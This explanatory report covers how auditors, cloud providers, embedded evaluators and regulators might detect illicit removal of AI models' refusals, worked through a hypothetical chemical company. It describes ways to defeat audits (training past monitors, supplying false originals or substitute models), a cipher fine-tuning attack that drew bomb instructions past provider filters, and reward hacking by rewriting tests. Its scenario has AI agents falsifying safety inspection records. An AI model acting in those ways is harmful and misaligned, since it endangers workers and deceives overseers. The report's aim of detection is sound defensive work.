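The remedy is attestation, or verifiable proof that a set of weights is what someone claims it is. A publisher can hash its model and sign the hash with a private key. The inspector then hashes the reference file and checks the signature against that hash using the publisher's public key. If the signature is valid, the file is the one the publisher signed, no matter who supplied it. Hurtado also mentions using secure hardware to prove how a model was trained, which could help when a model has gone through several stages of development.

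If the chemical company started from a well-known public model, the inspector may need only to download the original from its publisher. Attestation is harder if the company bought a customised model from a small supplier that never published a hash, because the inspector would then have to get the original from the supplier and decide whether to trust it. A valid signature also proves only where the file came from, so a publisher could sign a model that never refused anything.

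As an additional check, Hurtado proposes auditing the supposed original for signs of refusal removal, though nobody has tested this yet. The inspector could also send it harmful requests. If it fulfils most of them, it would be a poor basis for comparison, regardless of why it complies.

A failed attestation doesn't prove tampering, but without an attested original to compare against, the inspector should treat the comparison as unavailable, not as passed. Otherwise, a false original could produce a clean result. Hurtado recommends rejecting originals supplied by the party under audit for this reason.

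### When the inspected model is not the one in use

The company could also give the inspector an unmodified copy of its model. The copy would refuse harmful requests, its activations would look normal and its weights would match the publisher's hash. The test results would be accurate, but for a model that the company doesn't use. None of the detection experiments addresses this problem, because the researchers always knew which model they were testing.

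Even if the reference model is attested, the inspector has to confirm that the copy under test matches the running system, for example by hashing the weights on the company's servers. If a regulator had recorded the model's hash at deployment, a later mismatch would at least show that something had changed. Secure hardware could in principle report which weights it has loaded, but that would not reveal servers the company hadn't disclosed.

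The inspector could also give the supplied model the same orders, instructions and background documents, and see whether it writes records similar to the false inspection records. If it refuses every time, either something else wrote the records or the company has withheld part of what the original model received. If it complies, the result is harder to interpret, because an unmodified model may also falsify a record when the order looks routine.

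Auditing a publicly available service is easier because the auditor could send prompts as an ordinary customer and compare the replies with those of the supplied copy. Separate filters and hidden instructions can also cause differences, so the auditor would need to know which of these the service uses before concluding that the company had substituted another model.

### What each kind of concealment demands

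| Form of concealment | What the operator needs | What it can defeat | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing broad misalignment | A small amount of further training | Open-ended questions | Send harmful requests directly and check persona features |
| Confining misbehaviour to some contexts | Influence over the training, though it can happen by accident | Standard lists of questions | Use the company's own work orders and training data |
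| Training past the monitors | Full access to the weights, knowledge of the audit and technical skill | Activation and weight scores | Test behaviour as well |
| Supplying a false original | A modified model and a false statement | Comparisons with the reference | Get an attested original from its publisher |
| Supplying a different model for inspection | An unmodified copy and control over what the auditor sees | Every test of the supplied copy | Verify which weights the running system uses |

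The last two methods require no training and little skill, yet they defeat far more tests than the repair does. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore gain more from verifying where the models came from than from buying a more sensitive detector. Messenger's first check and direct harmful requests can work without a reference, but they are also useless if they are run on the wrong model.

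The methods also differ in how many people they involve. An engineer can repair a model's misalignment during ordinary work, perhaps without knowing that the repair destroys evidence. Giving an inspector the wrong model requires somebody to lie, and colleagues who maintain the real system may notice. Replacing employees with an obedient model removes many potential witnesses to the false inspection records, but the people who hide that model from the inspector can still reveal what they did.

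## False alarms, access and authority in real audits

Illicit refusal removal is probably rare among the models that a cloud provider or public site handles, so most alarms may be false even if the test is fairly accurate.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 fine-tuned models, and operators have illicitly removed the refusals of 100. Hurtado's two-signal audit, from *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, had a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 11% on unfamiliar model families. At those rates, it would flag 90 of the 100 tampered models and 1,089 of the 9,900 others, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes with a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, it would flag 56 tampered models and 99 others, so about 36% of its alarms would be correct.

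The two pairs of rates come from different test sets, so they don't show that the agent is the better detector. The result also depends heavily on how common tampering is. If p is the share of models that operators tampered with, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| Share of models tampered with | Right alarms at 90% detection, 11% false positives | Right alarms at 56.2% detection, 1% false positives |
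|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 5% |
| 1% | 8% | 36% |
| 10% | 48% | 86% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

A cloud provider that screens all its customers is probably near the top of this table. The inspector at the chemical company is further down, because a leak and false inspection records are already reasons for suspicion. If the inspector put the probability of tampering at 50% before running Hurtado's audit, an alarm would raise it to 89%.

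The false-positive rates are uncertain too. The confidence interval for Hurtado's rate runs from 3% to 22%. Among these 10,000 models, 23% of alarms would be correct at the 3% rate and 4% at the 22% rate. The agent's 1% rate is based on a single false alarm. At a 5% false-positive rate, the agent caught 60.1% of harmful fine-tunes, and about 11% of its alarms here would be correct.

A second test can reduce false alarms. Suppose the auditor sends harmful requests to all 1,179 models that Hurtado's audit flagged, and this test catches 90% of the tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 81 tampered models and about 54 others, so about 60% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic because a model whose refusals weakened by accident could be flagged by both.

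Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to a review rather than automatic rejection. Reviews cost money, though. If each review took four hours, one person would need more than two years to review the 1,179 original alarms.

### Innocent causes of an alarm

In these calculations, a model is innocent unless its refusals were removed illicitly, but the tests measure only whether the model has changed. Suppose the owners of another 300 of the 10,000 models had removed refusals with permission. A perfect test for refusal removal would flag 400 models, and only a quarter of them would have had their refusals removed illicitly.

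AI companies routinely make models that don't refuse requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside experts a helpful-only model so that they could test their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The experts judged how much the model would help a novice, which they could not have done if it had refused. Organisations that tested cybersecurity and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards.

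OpenAI also fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve with it. An auditor who found one of those versions on a server would have good technical reason to raise an alarm. The evidence that the work was permitted was in a paper and the model's system card, where OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted from the outside assessors who reviewed its method.

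Auditors may need a model with fewer refusals for their own work. Egler and colleagues ran their agent on Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the larger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to handle coded messages or material about weapons.

Ordinary fine-tuning is a more common innocent cause. Cao and colleagues found that even harmless data can weaken refusals. A more thorough audit doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. When Egler and colleagues gave their agent more tools, the risk scores of some benign models rose along with those of the harmful ones. If a model lost refusals by accident, an alarm still correctly indicates that the model has become less safe, even though the operator didn't intend it.

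Reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to score well without doing the task, can set off a persona monitor. For example, the model might rewrite a faulty test so that its code passes. In OpenAI's experiments, training on such cheating strengthened the toxic persona feature. A software company with badly written tests could accidentally produce the same effect without training its model against refusals.

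Merging models can cause a false alarm in an audit of the weights, and so can training that strengthens refusals. These innocent causes tend to affect different detectors, so an auditor can rule out some of them by combining tests, but that won't clear an authorised helpful-only model.

### Evidence of intent and permission

To call a removal illicit, an auditor must establish who changed the model, why they did it and whether anyone with authority approved it. The training data is often the best evidence of purpose. A few thousand examples of an assistant writing false inspection records at a manager's request would be hard to explain as an accident. A general collection of instructions and answers would support a claim that the refusals weakened by mistake. Abliteration may leave no training data, but it usually leaves a script and the list of prompts used to find the refusal direction.

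Training logs can connect the change to a person and a date. If an engineer started a training job two days after the agents refused the manager's order, and the agents began writing the records the following week, the sequence suggests a motive. The logs may also identify the starting model, which the inspector needs for a weight comparison.

Evidence of permission comes from other documents. The model's licence may forbid removing its safeguards, an operating permit may require the company to report changes to its compliance software, and an internal approval may show that a security team asked for an unrestricted copy. A missing approval doesn't prove that nobody gave permission, because small companies often agree to things without writing them down. Even a written approval isn't always a defence. The chemical company's manager presumably approved the retraining but had no authority to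 permit false safety records.

Employees can explain what the documents leave out, such as whether the engineers knew why the manager wanted the model. Their testimony matters more than usual because the company owns a model that will write false records on request, including backdated approvals. For the same reason, the inspector should give more weight to records held outside the company, such as a cloud provider's job log or emails on a supplier's server.

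### What cloud providers can see

A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers is in the best position to detect tampering. It could use any of the detectors in the previous sections, because it has the training data and both versions of the model. It also runs the modified model itself, so the customer can't supply a false original or show the auditor a different copy.

Providers are known to use simpler checks. Egler and colleagues list filters on the training data, evaluations of the finished model and moderation of its replies during use, and cite OpenAI and Microsoft for the evaluations. These checks are suited to catching a customer who uploads openly harmful examples, but are weaker against someone who prepares for them. All eight harmful models in the study came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service and evaded the existing defences.

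One attack taught a GPT model to converse in a cipher that replaces each letter with another. The harmful training examples were all in cipher, and the readable ones were harmless. The fine-tuned model behaved well when prompted in ordinary English. The auditing agent read three of the training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask both the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave instructions in cipher, which the agent decoded. Another published attack needs just ten examples to give the model a new, obedient identity.

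A provider can act without proving intent. Egler and colleagues would accept disrupting a legitimate customer whose fine-tuning had accidentally made a model harmful. The provider can withhold that model, explain why and let the customer try again with better data. Accusing the customer of fraud would require much stronger evidence.

Even with all this access, a provider could miss what the chemical company did. If the engineers wrote in their examples that nobody had inspected the valves, a reviewer would notice. But if the examples were just orders to record an inspection, they would look like any other company's paperwork, and the provider could not tell which inspections had taken place.

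A provider that only rents out hardware sees far less. It generally knows who the customer is, which machines they use and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. The customer installs the model and runs the training, and contracts or encryption usually keep the provider from looking inside. Usage records are unlikely to reveal that refusals were removed, since fine-tuning on a few thousand examples looks like many other small jobs and abliteration takes even less computing. The records could still help an inspector confirm later that a job ran on a certain date.

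Sites that host models for download have the weights of every uploaded model but usually not the training data, and they can often get the original model from its publisher. Hurtado designed the two-signal audit for these sites.

### Independent auditors inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests don't cover what the model does inside the company before then, or how well the company monitors it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. And a test would miss any removal of refusals that happens after it, as at the chemical company.

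Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the employee-level access Anthropic gives independent researchers. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such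 as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

METR had already done one assessment with deep access, estimating how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

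Readers of a published audit may have to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The work began in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it later announced in October. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and which conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

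OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering access to model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

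*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can question a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning, and review selected evaluations and many transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves which staff take part. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

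These terms would let Transluce use behavioural tests for refusal removal, but they mention no access to activations or weights. They also prevent Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Secretly removing refusals from such a model would be especially worrying, because no outside customer could notice. However, the full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers would see them.

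Apollo Research has the access most relevant to intent. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert human control. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, the first stage includes access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions and researchers who can provide context. With checkpoints from before and after a suspicious change, an auditor could compare the two versions' answers, then look up who ordered the change. However, Apollo's task is to investigate the models' behaviour, not to look for illicit retraining by staff.

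Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had secretly ordered the removal of a model's refusals, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could publish the allegation only if it found other evidence.

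METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can sample relevant checkpoints and read training and monitoring records, which suits behavioural tests. Goodfire will study the models' internals, so it is the best placed of the four to use activation monitors. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

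The new terms are still better than those OpenAI published a year earlier. Its sample contracts from November 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing and treated even the contract terms as confidential. Transluce and Apollo have now published their main conditions, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Shortly after Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges also quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering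 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

The objection about authority is particularly serious for illicit refusal removal, because company leaders who ordered the removal would also control the evaluators' access. They could end that access, although doing so suddenly would attract attention. Embedded evaluators are therefore a better safeguard against a team acting without its leaders' knowledge than against the leaders themselves.

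None of this applies to the chemical company, because the embedded evaluators work at companies that develop AI models and the chemical company only uses one. It could hire an independent auditor, but it would choose the auditor, the questions and the copy of the model.

### What regulators can demand

A regulator with legal powers can demand evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. So far, most AI rules concern the developers of powerful models and contain little about customers who retrain them.

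The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the chemical company retrained it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, the retraining used about one five-millionth as much text.

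Under the safety chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess serious risks and to revise the assessment when a model changes materially. The Act also empowers the Commission to request documents from providers and evaluate their models, with enforcement scheduled to begin in August 2026. These powers could help if a major developer secretly removed a model's refusals. In the chemical company's case, they would mainly help to obtain information from the supplier of the original model.

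The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

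The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is the most relevant to secret changes because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with the legal backing that METR lacks. The Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three proposals focus on frontier AI, so their main provisions would probably not cover an ordinary business that retrains a downloaded model.

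A public body may learn little by asking a developer for redacted information. In November 2026, the House of Commons committee on business and trade wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White (2026)). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

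The inspector at the chemical company may have stronger powers than any of these bodies, under laws unrelated to AI. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 allows inspectors to require documents and answers. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allows the government to require testimony and evidence under oath. These powers were written for evidence such as approvals, work orders and interviews with engineers. Whether they extend to a model's weights or a cloud provider's logs may depend on the case.

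### Which detectors each auditor could use

| Auditor | Usual access | Detectors within reach | Evidence of intent or permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that fine-tunes models for customers | Training data, both models, job logs | All of them | Good on who ran the job, weak on why |
| Provider that rents out hardware | Customer's identity and usage | None | Dates and payments |
| Site that hosts models | Uploaded weights, often the published original | Direct requests, activation and weight comparisons | The uploader's description |
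| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and conversations with staff, similar to a risk team's | Behavioural tests, and others if the tools allow | Potentially good, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, transcripts, selected evaluations | Behavioural tests | Limited |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, training data, intervention records, staff | Behavioural tests and review of data | Good within the agreed scope, with limits on publishing testimony |
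| Safety inspector | A copy of the model and whatever the law allows them to demand | Direct requests and activation scans, plus weight comparisons with a trusted original | Potentially the best |

The inspector has less technical access than a provider that fine-tunes models, but doesn't need to start with the model. The inspector can first establish that the inspection records are false by checking the condition of the valves, reading entry logs and interviewing the people who should have done the work. If the records are false, the company has a case to answer, whatever happened to its AI agents.

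The retraining matters for deciding who is responsible. The manager might say the agents made a mistake that an unmodified model would also have made. The inspector can test this by giving the original work orders to the company's model and an attested copy of the unmodified one. If only the company's model complies, the inspector can ask for the training logs from around the time its behaviour changed and question whoever started the retraining. A message from the manager asking the engineers to stop the agents from refusing would be far better evidence of intent than a high score on any detector.
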